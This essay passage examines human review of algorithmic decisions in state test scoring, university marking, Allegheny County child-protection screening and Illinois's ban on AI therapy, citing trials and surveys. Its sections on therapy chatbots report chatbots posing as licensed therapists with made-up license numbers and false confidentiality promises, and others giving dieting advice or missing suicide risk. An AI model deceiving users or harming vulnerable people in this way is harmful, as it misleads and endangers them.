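The engine scores every written answer first, and at least 25% then go to human scorers, including those on which the engine has low confidence, according to the Texas Education Agency. The agency's own study, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, found that the engine did perform poorly on those low-confidence answers, so the system was sending people the answers that most needed a human. The agency judged the scoring accurate and fair overall.

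Families and schools can also ask for a human to rescore a test. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* explains that the district's testing coordinator submits the request. The Dallas school district asked for thousands of rescores, and about a third of the scores went up, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. The increases did not sway the ruling on the district's complaint. The reasoning was that a rescore can show that the human and the engine disagreed, but not which of them was right.

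That reasoning is sound. The challenged cases are also not typical, as with insurance appeals, and many scores that look too low would rise on a second reading whether a person or a machine had given them. In England, human examiners mark the exams, and about a fifth of the grades that schools challenge still change. To find out whether the Texas engine is worse than people, the state would have to pick tests at random and have two people score each one without seeing the engine's score.

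The Dallas superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, wanted to change automated scoring so that families could trust it, not end it. A bill in the state legislature would have banned AI from scoring written answers.

### How scoring failures come to light

Massachusetts had a clearer failure in 2025, when AI gave wrong scores to about 1,400 essays in the state's tests. A third-grade teacher in Lowell noticed over the summer that the scores did not fit her students' essays, because she knew their writing and could read the essays alongside the scores. Her district told the state, and the testing company then found and corrected the other wrong scores.

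In September 2026 Texas raised the scores on roughly 27,000 of more than 1.6 million tests, about 1.7%, after experts rescored answers in which students type a number, word or phrase. The Texas Tribune reports that experts do this every year and that the scoring engine had not graded any of these answers. One middle school in Galveston gained six points on its state rating, enough to lift it from a D. Simple scoring methods can therefore also fail on a large scale, and a routine check can find errors that no family has complained about.

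### What students think of AI marking

Students tend to be "vehemently opposed" when surveys ask whether academics should use AI to mark their work, according to Jim Dickinson's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (Wonkhe, 2026). Dickinson gives these surveys little weight because they rarely mention whether a person would be involved or whether marking would become more consistent.

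In 2024 Fangyuan Chai and colleagues published three experiments in which a total of 466 college students read about evaluations by either a teacher or an algorithm. The students rated the algorithm as fairer, partly because they thought its process was more transparent. This is almost the opposite of Ofqual's view that AI marking is opaque. The students may have been thinking of favoritism by teachers, which they had probably seen, while few would have had reason to think about how a neural network works.

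There is very little evidence on whether students prefer AI or human markers when they know that both are equally accurate, and even less on parents. Qin and colleagues' results suggest that people should be fairly willing to accept AI marking of national exams if they think it is capable. Examiners are not supposed to know who a student is, so the worry that a machine will overlook what is unusual about her should matter less than it does in medicine. But a student may want comments on a draft from someone who has watched her improve. An experiment could give students the same disappointing mark from a human or an equally accurate AI, and vary whether a teacher would reread the work on request. The events of 2020 suggest that being able to get the work reread would matter more to students than who marked it first.

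### Whether a human review would help

A right to human review is worth less if reviewers defer to the machine. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether 1,339 Greek teachers would do so. Each saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the right mark, which was 8 in some cases and 2 in others.

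When the student deserved 8, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 if they thought an AI had. The paper's headline figure, a gap 22% larger with AI, comes from a regression that puts the difference at 0.3 points. When the student deserved 2, the supposed source of the mark made no significant difference. Teachers therefore corrected a harsh mark slightly less when they thought it came from an AI, even though they generally rated the AI less favorably. The larger problem is that they stayed so close to a plainly wrong mark from either source. As in radiology, judging the work first would help but take more time. According to Williamson's paper, quoted by Wonkhe, there is "no efficiency gain" if a person properly reviews every answer.

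Universities may have a legal reason to care whether an academic marked the work. In England and Wales, the ombudsman for student complaints cannot consider disputes about academic judgment, which it defines as matters where an expert's opinion is essential. It can't decide that an essay deserved a higher mark, but it can consider whether the university followed a fair process. Dickinson argues that who or what decided a mark is a question of fact, so the ombudsman could look into it.

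One MBA student has already complained that AI wrote the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the ombudsman found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to an AI detection tool. That defense will be harder once AI officially produces the first mark and an academic signs it. As with Cigna's doctors, the signature would not show that the academic had formed her own view, and the university might have to prove that she had read the essay.

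## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County

When somebody reports a family to the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a county screener recommends whether to investigate. An unnecessary investigation can be intrusive and damaging, while dismissing a report can leave a child in danger. Since August 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that rates the risk in each report from 1 to 20. A software fault later let researchers see whether screeners could tell when the score was wrong. The screeners often could, unlike the Greek teachers, who stayed close to a plainly wrong mark.

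State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, whatever the score. Screeners and their supervisors decide whether to investigate the rest, which make up roughly four in five reports and mostly allege neglect. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), before they had the tool, screeners could look up a family's records but had no efficient way to make sense of them all. They sent almost half of the lowest-risk reports for investigation and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones.

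### What the score predicts

The tool uses records the county already holds about the children, their parents, other people in the household and the alleged perpetrators, but it does not use race as an input. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a data system that links 21 sources, including child protective services, publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment, and jail bookings.

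The model estimates the chance that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. In the original version, each score covered a twentieth of the range of risk, so a 20 put a child in the riskiest 5% but did not mean that removal was certain. If several children live in the home, workers see only the highest score. The original version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the county dropped this prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

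The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the model predicts removal from the home, which is a decision made by caseworkers and a judge. They may remove a child who would have been safe at home, or never hear about one who is being harmed. The county also has more records on families who rely on public services than on families who pay for private treatment, so the model may partly be measuring poverty.

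Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) describes how, in 2020, the tool's developers and their colleagues compared scores with children's hospital visits for injuries. Children with high scores had more of these visits, so the score does provide some information about harm. But poverty could raise both the score and the number of injuries.

The screener gathers details from the caller, checks the records and runs the tool, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Under the rules the county described in 2024, a score of 18 or more in a home with a child under 16 sets the decision to "investigate" by default, and only a supervisor can change it. A score of 12 or less sets it to "don't investigate" if every child is at least seven. The investigators who visit families never see the score.

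### When the software showed the wrong scores

Until February 2019, the software often wrongly read parts of a family's history as zero. A parent with three jail bookings, for example, could appear to have none. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or close to it, and the wrong ones were more often too low than too high. The workers did not know about the fault, but they could see the correct records in the county's database.

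The fault accidentally created a natural experiment by showing workers false scores about real children, which researchers could not ethically do on purpose. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used recalculated scores for 11,802 reports from the tool's first 17 months to compare reports that looked equally risky on the screen but should have had different scores. A worker who simply followed the screen would have treated these reports alike.

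Workers did not simply follow the displayed scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low and around 30% when it was not. When the correct score was high enough to make investigation the default, they sent about the same share of reports for investigation regardless of the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

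Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. There was little sign that they corrected overestimates below the highest scores.

The workers were using the tool. After it was introduced, they still investigated about 45% of all reports, but they investigated 71% of those whose correct score called for mandatory investigation, up from 58%. This shift matters because workers who ignored the tool completely would also seem to be correcting its errors.

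The investigators' decisions suggest that many of the overrides were right. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and in 15% of the others. They had not seen the score, so it could not have influenced them directly. But they could read the same family history as the screeners and may have shared the screeners' assumptions about it.

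### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points if the county had let the score decide, compared with 9 when workers decided. The county then told the researchers that it used different data for its own analysis and sent them a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the study in an *Extended Analysis*, which produced the figures below.

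| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the tool because the researchers assumed that every child with a score of 15 or more would be investigated. That is 58% of all the children, which is more than the workers investigated. But investigating only the 26% whom the tool flagged as mandatory would still have left a gap of 11.7 points, so the workers' smaller gap does not come just from investigating fewer families.

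The new data also reversed the result on accuracy. The first analysis found the tool 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, and the second found it 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is better. They also point out that "accuracy" here means predicting the outcomes the tool was built to predict, which is not the workers' aim. Screeners mostly want to know whether a child is safe now.

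The tool's developers replied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) that the score-only comparison is "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That is a fair defense of the county, but the comparison is still the most direct way to estimate what the workers contribute.

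### Newer evaluations

Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared decisions before and after the county adopted the tool, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. The reduction was largest among reports with the highest scores, where the gap fell by 6.0 points from 9.2.

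This result complicates the case for human judgment. Workers kept the tool from producing a much larger racial gap, but the tool also reduced some of the gap in their own decisions. Before 2016, they investigated Black families more often than white families with equally high scores, and a default that was hard to override made their decisions more consistent.

Workers seem to have missed fewer serious cases even as the gap narrowed. The share of reports that workers dismissed but that were followed by a child's removal within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white families and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black families. Among the highest-scoring reports, however, more investigations ended without a removal. The visits may have helped some of those families and only intruded on others.

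Two of the three researchers built the tool, and the study uses removal both to train the model and to judge it. The overall gap in investigations partly returned in later years, though not for the highest scores. In its 2024 review, the county cited a draft of this study in which the tool cut the racial gap in removals by 73%. The published estimate is about half.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarizes an outside evaluation from Stanford that extends to March 2021. It reports that workers investigated more high-risk and fewer low-risk children than before. Investigators opened cases for 20% fewer of the children they investigated. But they also opened 18.4% fewer after reports of abuse, where the tool had no influence, so other changes at the agency were evidently affecting families too.

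The best evidence about harm comes from *Better Together?* (2025), by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, a randomized trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado. When workers could see the score, hospitalizations of children for injuries fell by 29%, and the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children was smaller. The trial compared workers with and without the score, so it supports giving workers the score but does not show how the score would have done alone.

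Allegheny County was still using its tool in October 2026. Oregon stopped using a similar algorithm, and California abandoned plans for one, partly because of concerns about race.

### Why workers disagreed with the score

Most of the county workers whom researchers visited in 2021 thought the tool scored families too high for having a long history with public agencies. One said that a prison term from a decade ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today," according to a blog post about the study from the research lab GroupLens (2022). Workers used old records to understand a family's situation instead of counting them against the family. A few deliberately tried to reduce racial gaps, but most said that narrowing them was a side effect of looking at the whole case.

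Another worker said that a family on welfare would score higher than a similar family with private insurance. But the county had stopped using welfare records in the model in 2018, though publicly funded treatment still appeared in its data and private treatment did not. Workers often had to guess how the tool worked. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with screeners who reran the model with slightly different data to see what would change. According to the county's review, some screeners felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing.

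Workers in Douglas County, Colorado, had similar objections. Wildeman and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of the workers' discussions and found that the workers ignored middling scores, paid attention to very high or low ones and rarely changed a decision to match the score. The workers complained that the algorithm relied too much on the past and did not account for context. The researchers found no resistance on principle, so these objections seem to be about how well the algorithm performs.

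### Why oversight worked better here

The best-supported explanation is that workers had information the model lacked. They had the caller's account, and they could open the correct record when the software wrongly treated a family's history as zero. A radiologist checking AI, by contrast, usually looks at the same scan as the AI. The county's review also cites a Colorado study in which staff relied less on the algorithm when they had better information from elsewhere.

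In the Allegheny study, workers caught scores that clashed with records they could see. That finding may not extend to cases where the records are correct but the model gives them the wrong weight, because there may be no clash for workers to notice.

Workers also had time to review each call. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that handling a call takes 25 to 35 minutes on average, whereas Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on a claim. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that years of working without a score might also have helped. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this and found no evidence that experienced workers compensated better for the fault, although newer workers followed the score more closely in general.

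The workers probably needed the authority to disagree with the score. They had it in practice, unlike naviHealth's staff, if Potter's account is right, since they left about a third of the "mandatory" flags uninvestigated. But authority alone doesn't explain why they disagreed more often when the score was wrong. The arbitrators in London were also free to reject the AI's opinion, and they dismissed 93 cancers.

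The evidence for supervisors' review is weaker. A supervisor approved every decision, so the data don't show which errors supervisors caught and which screeners caught. The special approval rule applied only when workers wanted to dismiss the highest-scoring reports, but workers were best at correcting scores that were too low. The rule may also have kept some mistaken flags in place, though Rittenhouse and colleagues credit it with catching serious cases that workers used to miss. Making overrides harder prevents mistaken ones but also correct ones, and nobody has tested how hard they should be in Allegheny County.

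### What a family can find out

A person decides whether to investigate, but that does little to make the decision accountable to the family. The investigator never sees the score, which protects the investigation from automation bias but means the investigator cannot explain what part the score played. An Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center reported in 2022 that families and their lawyers could not see the scores either.

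Rittenhouse and colleagues write that screeners do not normally learn what happened to a family, except in rare cases when a child dies or nearly dies. A screener is therefore much more likely to hear about a report she wrongly dismissed than about an unnecessary investigation. This could help explain why workers corrected low scores more readily than high ones. But the fault also made low scores easier to catch, because the missing history was in the database.

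In seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, participants worried that such tools would increase surveillance and perpetuate racism. They wanted affected families to have more say in how agencies use the tools, and thought the money would do more good if it went to families. The county's review describes their concerns as apparently unjustified and notes that nobody had shown them the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence might reassure people worried about bias, but it would not address the request for families to have more say.

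Families have a practical reason to want to see the score and the records behind it. The software misread some of those records for two and a half years, and the workers using it did not know about the errors.

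## Illinois's ban on AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy, even with a therapist watching the conversation. This is stricter than Allegheny County's approach to AI in child protection. The law makes no exception for chatbots that work, although there is now some evidence that chatbots can reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety.

### What Illinois forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, explicitly including therapy through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as any service to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioral health.

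Licensed therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". Therapeutic communication includes reassuring someone in distress as well as giving advice.

A therapist may still use AI to schedule appointments, process insurance claims, write up notes and find services for a client. Apparently, AI can also draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. She remains fully responsible for what the AI produces. If AI assists with a session that she records or transcribes, she must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get written consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

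The law does not specify what a review involves, so a therapist could approve a plan as quickly as Cigna's doctors signed denials. Therapists may also be poorly prepared to check these plans. The Office of Senator Padilla, who sponsored a similar bill in California, cites a survey in which 80% of American Psychiatric Association members were at least moderately concerned that mental health professionals lacked adequate training in AI.

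The law's definition of a licensed professional includes psychiatric nurses but not physicians. Travis Gilly argues that this exempts psychiatrists from the consent rules, in an article summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is hard to see why a client would need less protection from AI used by a psychiatrist than from AI used by a nurse.

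Illinois can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm done. The money goes to the state, and the law gives injured clients no new right to sue, so it does nothing to compensate them.

### Other states and enforcement

Nevada's law took effect a month before Illinois's. According to Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, it mainly targets what companies claim. Companies may not present an AI as a therapist or doctor, or offer one "specifically programmed" to provide professional mental health care. The maximum fine is $15,000.

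Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates them. A chatbot must disclose that it is not human before first use, when a user returns after seven days away, and whenever a user asks. Companies may not sell users' health information or messages. Filing a safety policy gives a company a legal defense. Utah takes a similar approach to AI prescribing.

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen, who works for an app maker, leaves out Colorado and Maine because he included only laws he could read in an official source. The laws described as bans also differ greatly. Tennessee's only stops companies from advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional.

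California's legislature passed a bill like Illinois's by 74 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate. The governor vetoed it on September 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates when someone complains. Its head, Mario Treto Jr., told the Daily Herald that he would look at "the letter of the law", but he declined to discuss examples. As of late 2026, the state does not seem to have announced any fines, and no company seems to have challenged the law in court.

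The law has affected companies anyway. Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* reports that the therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are harder to classify because they can comfort a distressed user without anyone advertising them as therapy, and the law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

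### Why legislators and therapists wanted the law

Some of the reasons for the ban concern safety, and so are objections to how well AI performs. The state wanted to protect patients from "unregulated and unqualified AI products" and was particularly worried about children, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025).

Other reasons concern licensing. The Consumer Federation of America complained to regulators in every state that chatbot characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio had posed as licensed therapists and given made-up license numbers. Clients who check a real therapist's license learn that someone has vouched for the therapist's training and that a board can discipline the therapist. A false number makes people think they have these protections when they don't. But a ban on false claims, like Tennessee's, would deal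 with this without banning AI therapy.

Licensing also protects therapists' incomes. The state gave "protecting the jobs" of mental health providers as one aim of the law. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers called the law a win for "public protection and professional integrity" in a press release from IDFPR (2025). Associations of psychologists and family therapists sponsored the California bill, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). These groups' financial interest is a reason to look closely at the evidence on safety, though they may still be right about it.

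Clients also need to know who can read what they say. According to the Consumer Federation of America, the same chatbot characters had falsely promised confidentiality. The Illinois law strengthens confidentiality for conversations with licensed professionals, but not for conversations with general-purpose chatbots. Utah protects users of mental health chatbots more directly by banning the sale of what they type.

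Finally, some people think therapy has to be a relationship between humans. Padilla argued for a "human centered approach" and said AI "cannot be the professional itself". Illinois exempts religious counseling and peer support, in which people who have lived through a mental illness or addiction help others. Priests and peer supporters don't need a therapist's license, so the state accepts emotional support from people who aren't accountable to a licensing board, as long as they don't present it as clinical treatment.

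Research can test the argument that clients need to feel understood. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users in a trial of the chatbot Therabot said they trusted it about as much as a mental health professional and communicated with it about as well. But someone might still object on principle that a suffering person deserves the attention of another person who actually cares.

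### Trials of therapy chatbots

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot and ran the first randomized trial of a therapy chatbot that uses generative AI. They recruited 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and assigned them to either use Therabot or join a waiting list (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*).

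Among Therabot users, symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorders. These figures overstate Therabot's effect, because people on the waiting list also improved. Over eight weeks, depression scores fell by about 7.9 points with Therabot and 4.2 points without it. Roughly half of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, but the remaining benefit is still substantial.

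The Therabot trial did not compare the chatbot with a therapist, so it can't show that AI works as well as human clinicians or better. WBHM's *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* nevertheless described the research as suggesting that AI could. Staff also supervised the chatbot closely, reading its messages after it sent them. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for example when it had given medical advice.

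A larger trial did include human therapy. In 2025, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to a chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*). A psychologist led the weekly 90-minute groups of about 20 students. The table shows average scores from a second paper on the trial, which analyzed 977 of the students (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support*). Higher scores mean worse symptoms.

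| | Anxiety before | Anxiety after | Depression before | Depression after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 7.64 | 6.72 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.15 | 7.88 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 7.91 | 8.90 |

Kai reduced anxiety by about two points more than group therapy did, on a 21-point scale. More than half of that difference arose because students in group therapy became more anxious, just as those on the waiting list did. This may be because the trial took place during Israel's war with Iran in June 2025. During the war, a chatbot that students could message at any hour may well have been more useful than a weekly meeting. But the result shows only that Kai worked better than a form of therapy that didn't help with anxiety in this trial, and one-to-one therapy might have done much better. For depression, Kai was not significantly better than group therapy.

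The average student had mild symptoms, and the researchers excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal or psychotic. Anat Shoshani, who led the trial, is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, according to HCPLive. Software flagged conversations with Kai that showed signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed them and could contact the student.

Other results are weaker:

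- Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. They found no significant differences between the groups.
- Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, reported large average improvements among 299 users of a model from Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash. There was no control group, and 57% of the users did not respond.
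- *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a meta-analysis, found that chatbots reduced depression (d = −0.40) but had almost no effect on anxiety (d = −0.03).

The Kai trial and the meta-analysis had different results for anxiety, perhaps because the chatbots and their users differed so much. Chatbots probably help some people with mild or moderate symptoms, but nobody has shown that they can replace a good therapist.

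### Evidence of harm

The evidence of harm comes mostly from simulated conversations and individual cases. *Illinois follows Nevada, prohibiting certain uses of chatbots* cites a study in which many general-purpose chatbots responded badly to prompts that simulated mental health problems. In a 2025 test by Jared Moore and colleagues, a user who had just lost a job asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 meters. Some chatbots listed the bridges and missed the possible suicide risk. Newer models may do better on such tests.

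Chatbots designed for mental health can also fail. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot Tessa after users reported that it had given them dieting advice.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* notes many reports of AI triggering or worsening symptoms of mental illness.

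Such cases don't show how common the harm is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be more than a million people a week. With that many people at risk, some would die even if ChatGPT had no effect. To find out whether chatbots raise or lower the risk, researchers would need to compare similar people who do and don't use them.

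Dependence is another concern. Lonely students wrote to Kai about twice as much as less lonely ones and saw larger reductions in anxiety. But Shoshani and colleagues cite research suggesting that strong attachment to a chatbot may make people lonelier over time. A three-month follow-up is too short to show whether it does.

The trials were small and some excluded the people most at risk, so they can't rule out the worst harms. Most of the reported deaths involve general-purpose or companion chatbots, with no clinician reading the conversation. The best trial results come from specialized chatbots that humans monitored. Illinois's law clearly bars specialized chatbots, but its effect on general-purpose ones is uncertain.

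### What people say and what they do

In May 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 US adults which tasks they would trust only a human healthcare provider to do. *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 62.9% chose adjusting their medicines and 54.8% chose emotional support, but only 31.8% chose dietary advice. Utah made a similar distinction when it let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions but not change them.

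In the same survey, people's reported behavior was more cautious than their opinions. About 45% did not reserve emotional support for humans, but only 10.1% had used AI for mental health or emotional support in the past three months, and 84.4% had never told an AI tool about a mental health concern. So the survey doesn't suggest that most people say they want a human and then confide in a chatbot. Some may, but the published figures don't show how many of the 10.1% had also said they would trust only a human.

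Still, 10.1% of American adults is about 27 million people. Use is also higher among the young. A 2025 study by Ryan McBain and colleagues found that about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21, and 22% of those aged 18 to 21, had used generative AI for mental health advice. Shoshani and colleagues cite a Deloitte survey in which 85% of generative AI users used it for personal purposes, but that broader figure can mislead because it includes matters such as life planning.

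Convenience and privacy seem to be important reasons for using a chatbot. In the Kai trial, some students in group therapy found it hard to attend a fixed weekly meeting, and 92.4% of Kai's users described it as supportive and non-judgmental. People can also be more willing to tell a machine something they are ashamed of. For them, having no person there to judge them is an advantage, even though it also means nobody is accountable to them.

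Someone who would choose a therapist over a chatbot may still use the chatbot if the therapist is too expensive or has a six-month waiting list, so her use of it does not show that she has stopped wanting a human. Some people object to AI therapists however well they perform.

### An accountable therapist or no therapist

The Illinois law protects clients who have a licensed therapist. The therapist cannot hand the conversation to a chatbot, and the client knows whom to question or report if the treatment goes wrong. The law does not help people without a therapist get one.

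By some estimates, the United States has one mental health clinician for every 340 people, WBHM reports. If a fifth of those people need help in a given year, each clinician would have almost 70 clients, but a therapist who sees clients weekly might manage only 25 at a time. In California, nearly a third of residents live in areas with too few providers, according to Padilla's own office.

The ban does not necessarily deprive all these people of effective care. A small randomized trial in London, *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, gave the chatbot Wysa to NHS patients who were waiting for therapy. Their depression scores changed by about the same amount as those of patients who waited without it. The trial had only 76 patients, 30 of whom dropped out, so it could have missed a useful benefit. But the result is not encouraging, because chatbots are supposed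 to help most when people are waiting for therapy.

A person in Illinois who can't get a therapist can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot, and probably will if Ash is unavailable. She would lose whatever safeguards a specialized app provides and still have no accountable therapist. Comparing chatbot use, waiting times and emergency visits in Illinois and neighboring states before and after August 2025 would help show whether this is happening.

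The state could instead allow a chatbot to treat people with mild symptoms if a named, licensed clinician monitored it and answered for its mistakes. That would resemble the arrangement in the Kai trial, but it seems to be illegal under the current law because the chatbot would be communicating therapeutically with clients. The law might even prohibit the software that alerts a clinician to a suicidal client, as a form of detecting a client's mental state.

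## Whether the demand fades as AI improves

Illinois's ban would apply even to a chatbot that outperformed every therapist in the state. Whether people would still want the ban depends on why they object to AI. If they object because it performs poorly, the demand for a human should shrink as AI improves. If they object on principle, the demand should persist, and objections should be strongest to AI in certain kinds of work, such as caring for children, however well it performs.

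Public opinion is an imperfect test of these predictions because people react to how good they think AI is, which may differ from how good it is. Companies also use AI for more serious decisions as it improves, so people may ask for a human more often even if nobody has changed their mind about any particular decision.

### Imagining AI that is better and cheaper

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate the two kinds of objection in a 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*. They surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, each participant rated a sample of occupations twice, first for AI as it was and then for an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The abstract, reproduced in *Are some applications of AI repugnant*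 (2026), gives 23,570 ratings, or ten per participant and about 25 per occupation.

*People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), SUFE's reprint of a Harvard Business School article, reports that the public supported automating 30% of occupations with AI as it was at the time, and 58% if AI were better and cheaper. People were ambivalent about or opposed to automating the other 42%. Automating about 12% of occupations, including therapists, childcare workers, clergy and funeral directors, provoked strong moral repugnance.

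Friis and Riley developed a scale to measure this repugnance, meaning how far people see using AI for a job as inherently wrong, whatever the benefits. It covers concerns about human dignity, feelings of betrayal and the belief that some uses should be off-limits. People who oppose AI therapists can score very differently. Someone who thinks chatbots miss the signs of suicide should score low, because a better chatbot would satisfy her, while someone who thinks a suffering person deserves another person's attention should score high.

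Sports medicine physicians were among the ambivalent cases, along with bakers and nuclear reactor operators. School psychologists were in what Friis and Riley call a moral friction zone, where AI can do the work but people reject it. The most protected occupations tend to involve caregiving, emotional labor, public speaking or spiritual leadership. If that pattern holds, people would probably resist AI more in nursing and the teaching of young children than in radiology, where most of the work is with images. Family doctors do some of both kinds of work.

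The jump from 30% to 58% is good evidence that many objections are about performance, and it agrees with the experiments in which the average patient chose the more accurate machine. But it may overstate how much people's views would change. For the second rating, the AI both performed better and cost less, so the lower cost could explain part of the increase. Participants also gave the two ratings one after the other, and some may have felt they should rate better AI higher. Riley warned that people might be less comfortable "when it actually starts happening".

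Automating an occupation is also a much bigger step than automating a decision. SUFE reports that about 94% of respondents favored using existing AI to assist human workers. A patient might oppose replacing doctors with AI and still be happy for software to read her scan.

### Opinion before and after ChatGPT

A better test would follow opinion as AI improves. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys of 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Respondents said how they thought seven decisions should be made, including diagnosing a patient, stopping a patient's treatment, hiring someone and releasing a prisoner. The table shows their average answers.

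| Who should decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI, with a human checking | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Only a human | 18.0% | 25.5% |

In both years, most people wanted humans and AI to work together, but the share who wanted no AI at all rose by more than seven percentage points. In 2023, about 40% wanted no AI in the most serious decisions, which included medical diagnosis.

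The rise seems to count against the idea that people accept AI more as it improves, since AI became far more capable in those 17 months, but doubts about its performance could also have caused the rise. By the second survey, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT, which in 2023 often made things up. People who had thought little about AI in 2022 may have learned about its mistakes along with its abilities, especially since Swiss news coverage of AI had tripled. Baumann and colleagues also told respondents to think about systems already in use, not machines that surpass human intelligence, so few were probably imagining an AI better than their doctor.

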